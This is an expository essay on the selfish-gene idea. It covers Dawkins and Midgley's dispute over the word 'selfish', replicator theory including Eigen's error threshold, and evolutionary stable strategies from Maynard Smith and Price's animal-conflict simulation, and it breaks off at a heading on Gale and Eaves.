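# Selfish genes, selfish memes and selfish goals: what the replicator analogy requires

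## What Dawkins meant by calling a gene selfish

The selfish gene is an idea in evolutionary biology that the zoologist Richard Dawkins popularised in his 1976 book *The Selfish Gene*. On this view, natural selection preserves the genes that leave the most copies of themselves, and an animal's traits can be understood as ways of spreading its genes, even when those traits harm the animal. Dawkins built on work by the biologists George Williams and W. D. Hamilton in the 1960s. He closed the book by applying the same reasoning to tunes, ideas and fashions, which he named memes, and in 2014 the psychologists Julie Huang and John Bargh applied it to a person's goals. Both extensions take the word "selfish" from biology, where it has a narrow meaning quite different from the everyday one.

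### Genes, alleles and fitness

A gene is a stretch of DNA, the molecule that carries hereditary information and that cells copy when they divide. Each gene has its place on a chromosome, one of the long DNA molecules in the cell, and many genes have rival versions in a population, called alleles, that can occupy the same place. Humans and most other animals have two copies of each gene, one from each parent, and either copy has an even chance of going to any particular child. The gene pool is all the genes in an interbreeding population. When one allele becomes more common at the expense of its rivals, the population evolves.

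Natural selection is the part of this change that depends on what the alleles do. If individuals differ in a trait that affects how many offspring they leave, the more successful variant will spread, provided that the offspring inherit it. *In Defence of Selfish Genes* (Dawkins, 1981) gives the hypothetical example of a prey species in which some animals run faster than others for reasons unconnected with their genes. Predators catch the slow ones in every generation, but the young of the fast runners are no faster than anyone else's, so the species does not change.

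Fitness here means the expected number of offspring or copies that a type leaves, not its health or merit. Because fitness is an expectation, a type does not become less fit when lightning happens to strike one of its members.

Geneticists also speak of a gene "for" a trait, and they mean less by it than the phrase suggests. Many genes contribute to the making of an eye. A gene for brown eyes is an allele that, in a normal environment and alongside the usual other genes, accounts for the difference between individuals with brown eyes and individuals without them. Dawkins compared the genes to a recipe. No word of the recipe corresponds to a particular crumb of the cake, but if a cook changes one word and bakes a hundred cakes from each version, that one word explains whatever consistent difference there is between the two batches. It follows that a complicated trait can have a simple genetic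 label. Were a single allele to prevent its carriers from learning to read, its ordinary alternative would count as a gene for reading, although reading takes a whole brain and some years of school. (The example is hypothetical; Dawkins knew of no such allele.)

### The unit that selection favours

Animals often help others to their own disadvantage. *Biological Altruism*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that this is puzzling because, if selection only ever favours some organisms over others, altruism should not evolve, since by definition it puts the altruist at a disadvantage. One solution is that altruism benefits the group, so that a group with many altruists may outlast a group of selfish individuals. Biologists before the 1960s often explained self-sacrifice, or restraint in breeding, as "for the good of the species".

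The difficulty is that restraint can disappear within a group even when it benefits the species. Suppose that every pair in a population of birds raises two chicks, and that this restraint keeps the food supply from collapsing. Now a hereditary variant appears whose carriers raise three. If offspring breed as their parents did, the ratio of the new type to the old grows by half in each generation. Starting from one pair in a thousand, the three-chick type makes up about three quarters of the population after twenty generations. The population may be heading for famine by then, but a future famine does not affect which type leaves more offspring now.

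In his 1981 article, Dawkins allowed that selection between groups could work under very special conditions, chiefly that members of a group share more genes with one another than with the population at large. Families meet that condition, but biologists already explained those cases by kin selection. Dawkins thought the philosopher J. L. Mackie had perhaps stumbled on another way to meet it. If a population can settle into either of two stable mixtures of behaviour, separate groups will tend to end up in different ones, and selection might then act on the differences between groups. Dawkins left open whether this would hold up in a mathematical model.

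Many biologists say that selection favours individuals. Dawkins accepted this as long as an individual's success is measured by how many copies of its genes reach later generations, including copies in the bodies of relatives it has helped. He thought that saying selection favours genes was essentially the same claim, but less likely to be misunderstood. His preference for the gene over the individual was therefore partly a choice about how to describe selection, whereas his rejection of the species was a disagreement about what happens in nature.

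### Selfishness as an effect

Dawkins defined "altruistic" and "selfish" by the effects of behaviour, not the motives behind it. An entity is altruistic if its behaviour increases the welfare of another such entity at the expense of its own, and selfish if its behaviour has the opposite effect. Welfare means chances of survival, and even a very small change in those chances counts. A man who nearly falls in while throwing a rope to a drowning stranger acts altruistically by this definition, even if he hopes for a reward.

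The definition applies equally well to things without motives. Dawkins would call an oak tree altruistic if it grew fewer leaves than was best for it and so spared nearby saplings from harmful shade. A biologist could then ask when selection would favour such a tree, and one possible answer is when the saplings are its close relatives.

A gene affects the development of a body, and it is the body that behaves. A gene's welfare has to mean the prospects of its series of copies, because no single molecule of DNA survives for long. When a gene gains, its alleles lose, because only one of them can occupy a given place on a given chromosome, and a larger share of the gene pool for one leaves a smaller share for the rest. Under the definition, then, a gene is selfish if its effects tend to increase its copies at the expense of its alleles.

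Put this way, "genes are selfish" is almost true by definition, since an allele that consistently helped its rivals to replace it would have disappeared. The consequence for animals is not true by definition: their traits will be the ones that helped genes to spread, even where another trait would have been better for the species or for the animal itself.

Maternal care shows how a selfish gene can produce an altruistic animal. A mother who feeds and guards her young gives up food and runs risks, which raises their chances of survival and lowers hers, so by the definition she is an altruist. Suppose one allele inclines mothers to care for their infants and another inclines them to neglect them. Each infant of a mother with one copy of the first allele has an even chance of carrying it too, and her care keeps that infant alive. The second allele tends to end up, as Dawkins put it, "in dead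 infant bodies". Over the generations the gene pool fills with alleles for care, so long as the young gain enough relative to what the mother loses. The allele can be selfish while the mother is altruistic because "selfish" here describes the effect on the allele's survival and "altruistic" describes the effect on the mother's. Neither word describes her feelings, and she may well be devoted to her infants.

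### Midgley's objection

In *Gene-juggling* (1979), the philosopher Mary Midgley objected that genes "cannot be selfish or unselfish, any more than atoms can be jealous", because selfishness requires a self and DNA has none. She took Dawkins to be defending psychological egoism, the doctrine that all human motives are at bottom self-interested. In her view, animal affection plainly contradicted that doctrine, so he attributed the selfishness to genes, where nobody could observe its absence.

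This misstates Dawkins's definition, and he said so with some heat. He had explicitly ruled out motives. He replied that a critic may dislike a technical definition, but may not substitute the word's ordinary meaning and then call the sentence nonsense. Physicists use "charm" as a technical term for a property of certain particles, and nobody objects that this isn't the word's ordinary meaning.

Dawkins had the better of the argument about calculation as well. Midgley had objected that animals don't keep track of favours but help one another out of liking and affection. Dawkins answered with the cleaner fish, which pick parasites off much larger fish, sometimes from inside their mouths. The large fish could swallow the cleaner at the end, but usually lets it go. Cleaners keep to fixed territories and the large fish return to them, so a fish that spares its cleaner can use it again, which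 is worth more than one meal. Selection will favour sparing the cleaner whether or not the fish understands this; only the biologist needs to calculate the benefit. By the same reasoning, affection is not evidence against the theory, since an allele for helping may work by producing affection.

Midgley's more durable argument concerned metaphor. She held that a scientific model is a carefully pruned metaphor. Biologists who speak of a "mechanism" in the cell have dropped the idea that a mechanism needs an inventor, and they must continue to do without it. If "selfish" is to serve as a model for genes, conscious motive must be dropped in the same way, and no later conclusion may rest on it. Yet Dawkins had written, on the third page of his book, that we should try to teach generosity and altruism "because we are born selfish". Nothing about the copying of genes supports that sentence, and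 the step from selfish genes to selfish people requires the conscious motive that he was supposed to have removed.

A little earlier in the book, Dawkins had compared genes to successful Chicago gangsters. Both had prospered in a highly competitive world, and he argued that one could infer something about their qualities from this. Midgley read the comparison as a slur on people. Dawkins protested that he had been talking about genes, and that a man who had risen to the top of the Church of England would have served just as well. He was right about the subject of the comparison, but Midgley had a better point in the parallel she offered instead. She described travellers who had each crossed a desert alone and unknowingly used up water that would have saved others. Their survival is evidence that they were strong, but not that they were callous.

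### Whether a redefined word stays redefined

Midgley (1983) replied to Dawkins's comparison with charm in *Selfish Genes and Social Darwinism*. She apologised for her earlier temper, accepted that biologists had been right to correct loose talk of group selection, and concentrated on the vocabulary. Physicists can borrow "charm" safely because no sentence about a particle's charm makes sense in the word's ordinary meaning. But many of Dawkins's statements about selfishness do make sense in the ordinary meaning, and they appeal to readers who already suspect the worst of people. In her view, a good technical term narrows a word's usual meaning, whereas Dawkins's use of "selfish" falls outside it, since the ordinary word is mainly about motive. She asked why biologists could not write "self-replicating" or "competitive" instead.

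She also said that a careful writer keeps such a word away from emotive language, defines it before using it, and leaves it out of the title. Dawkins had written of "ruthless selfishness" two pages before he gave the definition, and he put "selfish" in the title. He later recalled, in his introduction to the thirtieth-anniversary edition of 2006, that the publisher Tom Maschler had urged him to call the book *The Immortal Gene*, and he conceded that Maschler may have been right.

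The harm in calling something "selfish" depends on what the thing is. Dawkins observed that if he wrote about a "selfish elephant" he would have to state again and again which meaning he intended, because elephants may well have feelings like our own selfishness. He thought genes were safe because nobody could sensibly credit them with feelings, and he was right about sentences that are only about genes. But the same caution applies even more to human beings, and his book says a good deal about them. Midgley pointed to a passage near its end where Dawkins describes pure, disinterested altruism as something that "has no place in nature". By his own definition that is false, since nature is full of altruism and the book spends chapters explaining it. The passage makes sense only if "disinterested" refers to motives, which Dawkins had put aside.

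So Dawkins was entitled to his definition, and Midgley's first attack did not address it. But she was right that a redefined word keeps its old associations, and the clearest evidence is that they misled Dawkins himself.

### Imagining a gene that chooses

None of this rules out personification as an aid to thought. Hamilton had used it openly in a 1972 paper on altruism in social insects, where he asked readers to suppose, temporarily and for vividness, that a gene had intelligence and some freedom of choice. The imaginary gene wants to increase the number of its copies, and it can make its carrier either look after its own reproduction or help a relative. The story represents the question of which of two alleles with these different effects would leave more copies. Dawkins adopted the device on the condition that he could always translate it back into respectable terms.

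That condition can be used as a test. Midgley quoted as a plain blunder Dawkins's remark that a gene for sexual reproduction "manipulates all the other genes for its own selfish ends". The remark can be translated into a claim about copies, namely that an allele causing its carriers to reproduce sexually can spread in competition with its alternative, whatever this does to the copying of the other genes in the body. Geneticists may dispute whether that is true, but the remark still passes the test. Dawkins's statement that "we are born selfish" fails because it cannot be translated into a claim about copies.

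The device can also mislead by suggesting that genes plan for the distant future, as Midgley's own use of it shows. She argued that a gene that really planned would have to look after the many other genes it depends on and the possible mates of its carrier's descendants, and so ultimately the whole species and its environment. That would be true of a planner, but alleles spread or dwindle according to their effects in each generation. In the imaginary birds, the allele for a third chick spreads even though it ruins the food supply on which its own later copies depend. Hamilton's gene is therefore unlike an ordinary person, because it has to be good at counting copies but take no account of the distant future.

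Dawkins withdrew the phrase "born selfish" in the 2006 introduction to *The Selfish Gene*. He called it misleading and asked readers to mentally delete the "rogue sentence" and others like it, though he still thought teaching generosity was a good idea. He explained that he began to think clearly only in 1978 about the difference between replicators, the things that selection preserves as copies, and vehicles, the bodies that carry them.

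## What makes something a replicator

In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), Dawkins formally defines a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made", which is loose enough to include a page that someone photocopies as well as a gene. Most things that meet this definition never evolve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), Dawkins thought that a replicator's success depends on its longevity, fecundity and copying-fidelity.

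Fecundity is the rate at which copies appear, and fidelity is their accuracy. Longevity is how long the series of copies lasts, rather than any single copy. When a cell copies a DNA molecule, the two strands separate and each new molecule keeps only one of them. But the sequence of bases, the chemical letters of DNA, is preserved, and it can survive for millions of years in molecules that each last only a short time.

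### Why the lasting unit is short

Sexual reproduction breaks up long sequences. A parent passes half of its genome (its complete set of DNA) to each child, and on average a quarter reaches each grandchild. The parent's distinctive combination of genes is gone after one generation.

Chromosomes do not stay whole either. When the body makes eggs or sperm, the two chromosomes of each pair line up and exchange segments, a process called crossing-over. Each chromosome a child receives is therefore usually a patchwork of the parent's two. In humans, a crossover falls within any given million bases roughly once in a hundred generations. At that rate, a stretch of a thousand bases breaks on average once in a hundred thousand generations, while a chromosome of a hundred million bases breaks in most generations.

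The stronger the selection, the longer a stretch of DNA can be and still count as a gene. Williams defined a gene in 1966 as any hereditary information that selection favours or disfavours at several or many times the rate at which the information changes. If a million-base stretch gives its carriers 10 per cent more offspring, and crossing-over breaks it in about 1 per cent of cases per generation, selection is ten times faster and the stretch can spread as a unit. If the advantage is only 0.1 per cent, crossing-over breaks up the stretch long before selection can make it common, and only shorter pieces count as genes. A gene in this sense therefore has no fixed length, and Dawkins accepted that in a species with sex but no crossing-over each chromosome would be a replicator, and that in a species without sex the whole genome is one.

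Dawkins did not count organisms as replicators, even those that reproduce without sex, because they cannot pass on changes in their own structure. Some stick insects reproduce without mating, and their daughters closely resemble them. But if a mother loses a leg, her daughters still have six, whereas they do inherit a change in the DNA of her eggs. The rule has exceptions, since some chemical changes that affect how cells use their genes do pass from one generation to the next.

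### How accurate the copying has to be

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen calculated how much copying error a replicator can survive. If a sequence has *L* positions, each with an independent chance *u* of being copied wrongly, a fraction (1 − *u*)^*L* of its copies is intact. Suppose that one type leaves two copies for every one that its rivals leave, and that any copy with an error joins the rivals. The type can persist only if its copying rate relative to its rivals, here 2, multiplied by its intact fraction is greater than 1.

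For a sequence of 1,000 positions with one error per thousand, the fraction of copies that are intact is 0.37. A type that copies itself twice as fast as its rival therefore leaves 2 × 0.37 = 0.74 intact copies for each one the rival leaves, and it dies out. Halving the error rate raises the intact fraction to 0.61 and the ratio to 1.21, so the type survives.

| Length | Error rate per position | Speed relative to rivals | Intact fraction | Speed × intact fraction | Outcome |
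|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.74 | dies out |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 2 | 0.61 | 1.21 | survives |
| 2,000 | 0.0005 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.74 | dies out |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 4 | 0.37 | 1.47 | survives |

If a population starts with only the fast type and each round of copying replaces the whole population, the fast type makes up about 1 per cent of it after ten rounds at the higher error rate. At the lower rate, its share settles at about 21 per cent. Its faulty copies and their descendants make up the rest.

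The product equals 1 at the boundary. For a type with *L* positions that copies *s* times as fast as its rivals, this happens at an error rate per position, *u*, of about ln(*s*)/*L*. With *s* = 2 and *L* = 1,000, the rate is about 0.0007. Doubling the length halves the tolerable error rate. Greater speed compensates poorly for inaccuracy because the formula depends only on the logarithm of speed. At one error per hundred positions, a type with 1,000 positions would have to copy about 23,000 times as fast as its rivals to survive.

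Eigen and Peter Schuster called the collapse beyond this boundary an "error catastrophe". *How Much Information Can Natural Selection Maintain?* (Altenberg, 2019) quotes their 1977 conclusion that selection can maintain only a limited amount of information in a single replicating unit. They added that evolution is fastest at the threshold itself. Perfect accuracy is therefore not ideal, because without errors there are no new variants to select. Berger and Cerf (2024) derived exact formulas for the case where one sequence outperforms all the others by the same margin, and used them to prove the threshold in a new way.

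That case is a simplification. Many errors in real DNA are harmless, so the relevant length is closer to the number of positions where an error would be harmful. If different errors slow copying by different amounts, the tolerable error rate need not fall in simple proportion to length. Errors are also unusually easy to count in DNA, because each position holds one of four bases and a copy either matches or does not. Other objects may count as copies under a rough description but not under a finer one.

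Eigen's argument implies that longevity, in the sense that matters for evolution, is mostly a result of the other two properties on Dawkins's list, fecundity and copying fidelity. A type lasts if it makes enough copies and enough of them are accurate.

### Vehicles and interactors

Even a perfectly copied gene does not interact with the environment directly. In 1977 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould objected to Dawkins that selection cannot act on single genes, because whole organisms live or die, and separate genes do not build separate parts of an organism. Godfrey-Smith (2000), in *The Replicator in Retrospect*, observes that the two sides shared an account of selection but stressed different parts of it. Dawkins was asking what passes its structure down the generations, while Gould was asking what succeeds or fails in the environment.

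Dawkins used the term "vehicle" for the second role. A vehicle is a fairly discrete thing, usually an organism, that houses replicators and can be regarded as a machine for preserving and spreading them. This definition makes the vehicle secondary to the replicator, and Dawkins later said he had "coined the term 'vehicle' not to praise it but to bury it". He observed in *Replicators and Vehicles* (1982) that wings are obviously for flying and webs for catching insects, but that DNA is not "for" anything. He treated a body's adaptations as being for the good of its replicators.

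In 1980, the philosopher David Hull drew a more neutral distinction, between replicators and interactors, which does not treat an organism as a machine that belongs to its genes. A replicator passes on its structure largely intact through successive copyings, while an interactor deals as a whole with its environment in a way that leads some replicators to leave more copies than others. In soot-darkened woods, for example, birds find pale moths more easily than dark ones. The moths are the interactors because they are what the birds eat, and the alleles for wing colour are the replicators.

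An interactor can be an organism, but it can also be as small as a sperm cell or as large as a beehive. Some stretches of DNA are both replicators and interactors, because they get extra copies of themselves into the genome without doing anything for the body. Hull also counted organisms that reproduce asexually as replicators, since a daughter bacterium inherits most of its parent's structure. He and Dawkins disagreed about the stick insect partly because "largely intact" is a matter of degree.

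The question "what does selection act on?" therefore has two answers, and a biologist who gives one of them has not refuted the other.

### Active, passive, germ-line and dead-end replicators

*The Extended Phenotype* also sorts replicators in two ways, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) sets out. An active replicator influences its own chances of being copied, while a passive one does not. Most genes are active because they affect the body. A stretch of DNA is passive if the cell never transcribes it into RNA, through which genes have their effects. The cell still copies such DNA whenever it divides, but the sequence doesn't affect how often this happens.

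Replicators are also either germ-line or dead-end. A germ-line replicator could be the ancestor of an indefinitely long line of copies, whereas a dead-end replicator's line must stop. The DNA in a hen's egg is germ-line and the DNA in her wing is dead-end, although her wing cells copy it many times while she grows. A germ-line replicator needs only the potential for such a line. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) repeat the philosopher Robert Brandon's example of a gene in a sperm that fails to fertilise an egg, which is still a germ-line replicator although it leaves no descendants.

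Dawkins was mainly interested in replicators that are both active and germ-line, because he expected the world to fill with adaptations that preserve them. Passive replicators can become common by luck or by lying close to a successful gene, but not through their own effects.

Dead-end replicators are more complicated, because selection can work on them for as long as the body lives. For example, the antibody genes in the immune system's B cells mutate at very high rates during an infection, and the cells whose antibodies bind best to the invader multiply most, so binding gets stronger over successive rounds. This is selection among copies with inherited differences, but almost all of the resulting fit between antibody and invader is lost when the animal dies. The example also shows that there is no universal standard of fidelity, since a mutation rate that would be ruinous in the genes an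 animal passes to its young is useful in B cells.

### What counts as a copy

The word "replicator" suggests something that copies itself, but the geneticist Richard Lewontin objected that genes don't copy themselves. Proteins in the cell make new DNA, using the old DNA as a model. Lewontin argued that if anything replicates itself, it is the whole organism.

Godfrey-Smith accepts the point about genes but keeps the concept of a replicator by defining the copy first. On his definition, Y is a replicate of X if the two are similar in the relevant respects and X helped to produce Y in a way that is responsible for the similarity. X does not have to do the copying. When a page is photocopied, the machine makes the copy, but the marks on the page explain the marks on the copy. He remarks that "replicatee" would often be a better word than "replicator".

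This definition excludes human thumbs. They recur in every generation, and a parent's thumbs even help in raising a child who will have thumbs, but they do not determine how the child's thumbs look. For example, a scar on the parent's thumb does not reappear on the child's. The definition also excludes certain enzymes that would count as replicators under an earlier definition by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who defined a replicator as something that can arise only if a structure of the same kind is already nearby. Cells need these enzymes to make any protein, including more of the same enzymes, but the enzymes' structure comes from the genes and not from earlier enzymes.

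Godfrey-Smith also limits the concept to explaining why differences between parents reappear as differences between their offspring. Replicators alone don't explain how an animal is rebuilt in each generation, because that takes the whole life cycle, including the egg, cell machinery, food and shelter. Similarly, when geneticists speak of a gene "for" a trait, they have always been making a claim about differences.

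The copying may take a roundabout route. Godfrey-Smith imagines an organism that starts life with DNA, makes proteins from it, destroys the DNA, and at the end of its life makes new DNA by reading the proteins backwards. (No known organism can do this last step.) Each variant would alternate between two physical forms, and a mutation in either would be passed on. A young bird that learns its song from an adult is a real example, because the pattern alternates between sound and a structure in the brain. He still counts the song as a reasonable candidate for a replicator. But the more causes that contribute to the next instance, and the more points at which differences can arise, the harder it is to say that any earlier thing was responsible for the likeness. He suspects that much of human culture is like this.

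### Evolution without replicators

Godfrey-Smith argues, with some caution, that natural selection does not always need replicators, although Dawkins and Hull both tended to write as if it does. Godfrey-Smith starts from Lewontin's 1970 recipe, which requires that individuals vary, that some variants leave more offspring, and that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other members of the parents' generation. This resemblance need only be a correlation, whatever produces it.

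The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an asexual population in which half the individuals have size 0.75 and half have size 1. Each small individual has three offspring, of sizes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.95. Each large one has four, of sizes 0.8, 0.8, 1 and 1. The offspring of small parents average 0.85 and those of large parents 0.9, so a difference of 0.25 between parents shrinks to 0.05 between their offspring. Heritability, the share of a difference between parents that reappears on average in their offspring, is therefore 0.2.

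In this example, poor inheritance weakens selection but does not stop it. The average size rises from 0.875 to about 0.879, and it would have stayed at 0.875 if both types had left equal numbers of offspring. If every offspring had matched its parent, the average would have reached 0.893, a rise five times as large.

The philosopher Pierrick Bourrat defends the replicator model by arguing that when offspring differ from their parents, something other than selection has introduced new variation, much as mutation does. On this view, the example mixes selection with another process, and the replicator model describes what selection would do alone. This is a reasonable way to divide up the change, but it still implies that selection was at work in a population whose members do not make faithful copies.

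There is also a historical reason to think Godfrey-Smith is right. Accurate copying depends on elaborate machinery, and if selection built that machinery, some selection must have come before it. Bourrat's computer models in *From Survivors to Replicators* (2014) go further by starting with entities that merely persist for different lengths of time. The difference may matter little in practice for living things on Earth. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry cautiously suggested that, in chemistry, only the copying of DNA and similar molecules can reliably transmit an open-ended range of variants.

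### Whether selfishness needs replicators

An organism can be selfish without being a replicator. By Dawkins's definition, an animal that drives its neighbours off their food is selfish even if it leaves no offspring.

A gene's case is different because its welfare lies in its series of copies, and without that series it has little or no welfare. In the example of the two sizes, a large parent is 0.125 above the average of its generation. If the same heritability holds from then on, its children are on average 0.025 above the original average, its grandchildren 0.005 and its great-grandchildren 0.001, not counting any further selection. Selection has shifted the population slightly, but the parent's size advantage has mostly disappeared, and "large size" has not multiplied at its rivals' expense.

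Exact copies are not necessary, however. The encyclopedia's other example keeps the same parents but gives the small ones offspring of sizes 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the large ones offspring of sizes 0.75, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.25. None of the large parent's offspring is the same size as the parent, but their average size is exactly 1. If this continues, the descendants of large parents will stay larger on average and make up a growing share of the population, so one could fairly say that the large line gains and the small line loses. The selfish-gene idea requires only inheritance good enough for a difference to last while selection acts on it. Eigen's threshold quantifies that condition in one simple case.

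Dawkins regarded replicators as the ultimate beneficiaries of evolution. Godfrey-Smith replies that there are facts about which things survived and multiplied, and what helped them do so, but no further fact about who ultimately benefited. If he is right, a selfish gene's only gain is an increase in the number of its copies. This makes it possible to test whether a meme or a goal is selfish in the same sense.

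### Four requirements

For something to be selfish in the way a gene is, four things have to be true of it.

1. Its copies form lineages. Each copy must be able to serve as the original for further copies. A hundred photocopies of one notice do not form a continuing lineage if nobody ever copies the copies.

2. The copies inherit differences. One fire can light another, but the new fire burns hot or cool according to its own fuel, so fires multiply without passing on what distinguishes them. The inheritance can be imperfect, provided that differences last long enough for selection to act on them.

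3. Those differences affect how many copies appear. Passive DNA fails here. Cells copy it faithfully, and its variants may become common or rare, but not because of anything they do.

4. The number of copies can part from the welfare of the carrier. The allele for maternal care gains copies while the mother runs risks and goes short of food. Eigen's bare molecules can meet the other three requirements, but they have no carrier, so nothing else bears the cost of their success. And if a carrier always did well exactly when its genes did, calling the genes selfish would add nothing to calling them successful.

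## How evolutionary game theory measures payoffs in offspring

The number of copies a variant leaves often depends on what the rest of the population is doing. Maynard Smith (1982), in the *Introduction* to *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, compared two traits of soaring birds. A biologist can explain the shape of their wings from lift, drag and the limitations of feathers, without considering how other birds behave. But how far the birds disperse also depends on other birds, because they are possible mates and competitors for food. Evolutionary game theory deals with traits like dispersal, whose fitness depends on how common each alternative is. It takes its mathematics from the game theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed for human conflicts, but it measures success in offspring.

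### Utility and payoff

In classical game theory, utility is a number that represents how strongly a player prefers one outcome to another. Riechert and Hammerstein (1983), in *Game Theory in the Ecological Context*, use the game of chicken as an example. Two people ride bicycles at each other. If only one swerves, that person pays the other $10, and if neither does, each has a $100 repair bill. The solution for rational players is to swerve nine times out of ten, assuming their utilities are proportional to these dollar amounts. Someone who would rather crash than look like a coward has different utilities and is therefore playing a different game.

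Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, considered putting money, injury and death on a single scale a major difficulty in applying game theory to people. With animals the difficulty disappears, at least in principle, because a wound, a lost meal and a wasted hour all change the number of offspring an animal can expect, and a biologist can add those changes together.

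An organism does not need preferences to have a payoff in offspring. Riechert and Hammerstein's main example is a desert shrub that "plays" by growing either shallow or deep roots. The shrub follows an inherited programme, and its "decision" is the long-term result of selection among shrubs with different programmes. Maynard Smith wrote in his 1982 book that population dynamics and stability replace rationality, and Darwinian fitness replaces self-interest. He found it paradoxical that game theory had proved easier to apply to biology than to the economic behaviour it was designed for.

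Utility and payoff can differ even for the same individual. A woman who never wanted children and has none may be entirely satisfied with her life, so her utility is high although her payoff in offspring is zero. Biologists still find it convenient to talk as if animals were choosing. Maynard Smith, quoted in a review of the book in the London Review of Books, used human analogies to suggest hypotheses but rejected any that he could not restate as a model of a population. This safeguard resembles the condition that Dawkins set for talking about genes.

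### The 1973 simulation

Animals of the same species often fight with restraint. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer bucks crash their antlers together but do not attack an opponent that turns away and exposes its side. Biologists usually explained this restraint by its benefit to the species. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, asked whether it could also benefit the individual.

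They used a computer to simulate contests between two animals that moved in turn. On each move an animal could use a conventional tactic (such as wrestling), use a dangerous one (such as biting) or retreat, which ended the contest. Each dangerous move had a 10 per cent chance of seriously injuring the opponent, and a seriously injured animal always retreated. All the animals fought equally well and had no memory of earlier contests, so they differed only in their strategies:

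- Mouse never uses dangerous tactics, and retreats at once if its opponent does.
- Hawk always uses dangerous tactics, and continues until it suffers a serious injury or its opponent retreats.
- Bully starts with dangerous tactics, but reverts to conventional ones if its opponent fights back, and retreats if the opponent makes a second dangerous move.
- Retaliator fights conventionally, but answers a dangerous move with another.
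- Prober-Retaliator is like Retaliator, except that it tries a dangerous move 5 per cent of the time. It presses on if the opponent does not respond in kind, and stops if the opponent does.

The computer ran 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen possible pairings of five strategies, including each strategy against itself. An animal scored 60 for winning, −100 for a serious injury and −2 for each scratch (a dangerous move by the opponent that did no serious harm). Animals that escaped serious injury also scored between 0 and 20 for saving time and energy, with the highest scores for the shortest contests. The scores represent contributions to reproductive success. Maynard Smith and Price chose them to suit a species in which males have several chances to mate, and did not measure them in any real species.

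The table gives the average score of the strategy on the left against each opponent.

| | Hawk | Bully | Mouse | Retaliator | Prober-Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −19.5 | 74.6 | 80.0 | −18.1 | −18.9 |
| Bully | 4.9 | 41.5 | 80.0 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| Mouse | 19.5 | 19.5 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 17.2 |
| Retaliator | −22.3 | 57.1 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 23.1 |
| Prober-Retaliator | −20.1 | 59.4 | 56.7 | 26.9 | 21.9 |

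In a population made up almost entirely of Hawks, only the payoffs against Hawks (the Hawk column) matter. A Hawk averages −19.5, because it wins about half its fights (scoring 60) and is seriously injured in the other half (scoring −100), which averages to about −20. A Mouse never beats a Hawk, but it retreats unhurt and scores 19.5, nearly all for saving time. A Bully scores 4.9. Alleles for Mouse and Bully behaviour will therefore spread at the expense of those for Hawk behaviour, even though a Hawk scores 80 against a Mouse.

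A population of Mice is not stable either, because Hawks and Bullies score 80 in it and Mice score only 29. In a population of Retaliators, however, no other strategy scores more than the Retaliators' own 29. Maynard Smith and Price expected selection to produce a population of mainly Retaliators or Prober-Retaliators, both of which usually fight with restraint.

They thought moderate changes to the scores and probabilities would not alter this result, but very large ones would. If a single dangerous move had a 90 per cent chance of causing serious injury, striking first would be such an advantage that Hawk would be stable. Hawk would also be the best strategy if retreating unhurt lowered an animal's score as much as a serious injury. This could happen in a species whose males fight only once and whose reproduction depends entirely on the result. Retreating benefits the Mouse only because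 it may mate later, so the payoff from one fight depends on how much the animal can expect to reproduce afterwards.

### The conditions for an evolutionarily stable strategy

Maynard Smith and Price called a strategy evolutionarily stable if, roughly, no mutant would have higher reproductive fitness when most of the population adopts it. In *The basic model*, a chapter of his 1982 book, Maynard Smith defined an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) as one that no mutant strategy could invade under natural selection if all members of the population adopted it. A strategy specifies what an individual will do in any situation it may face. He added that the idea applies equally well to traits other than behaviour, such as the growth form of a plant or the age at which an animal first breeds.

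The payoff became more exact as well. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, defined it as the change in the expected number of offspring that results from adopting a strategy. If E(I, J) is the average payoff to an animal that plays I against an opponent that plays J, then I is an ESS if one of these conditions holds for every alternative J:

1. E(I, I) > E(J, I)
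2. E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J)

To see where the conditions come from, suppose that a small fraction *q* of the population plays J, the rest play I, and animals meet at random. The average payoffs are then:

- for I: (1 − *q*) E(I, I) + *q* E(I, J)
- for J: (1 − *q*) E(J, I) + *q* E(J, J)

When *q* is tiny, each sum depends almost entirely on its first term, which gives condition 1. If the first terms are equal, the rare meetings with J players determine which strategy does better, which gives condition 2. A tie matters because a mutant that does as well as everyone else can become more common by chance, and its carriers will then begin to meet one another.

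Riechert and Hammerstein relate these conditions to the Nash equilibrium, the basic solution in classical game theory. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. An ESS must be the best reply to itself, or tie for best, so a population of animals that all play it is in a Nash equilibrium. The second condition excludes equilibria that a mutant could undermine by becoming more common through drift. This is why selection can often lead organisms that cannot reason, such as shrubs, to the same solution that rational players would reach by reasoning.

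Retaliator does not quite pass the test. Neither a Retaliator nor a Mouse ever makes the first dangerous move, so all the contests between them are conventional and all four payoffs are the same:

- E(Retaliator, Retaliator) = E(Mouse, Retaliator) = 29.0
- E(Retaliator, Mouse) = E(Mouse, Mouse) = 29.0

The first line rules out condition 1. Condition 2 requires Retaliator to do strictly better against Mouse than Mouse does against itself, but the second line shows that they tie. Maynard Smith and Price called Retaliator an ESS because no other strategy did better, but it does not meet the strict definition in the same paper.

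Because Mice and Retaliators tie, Mice can become more common among Retaliators by chance. By probing, a Prober-Retaliator scores 27.7 more than a Retaliator does against a Mouse, but 2.1 less against a Retaliator. When Prober-Retaliators are rare, the gain and the loss balance if Mice make up about 7 per cent of the population, since 0.07 × 27.7 and 0.93 × 2.1 are both about 1.9. Above that level, Prober-Retaliator replaces Retaliator as the main type. Maynard Smith and Price also noted that real populations include young, old and sick animals that behave like Mice for reasons unconnected with their genes.

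### Gale and Eaves's correction

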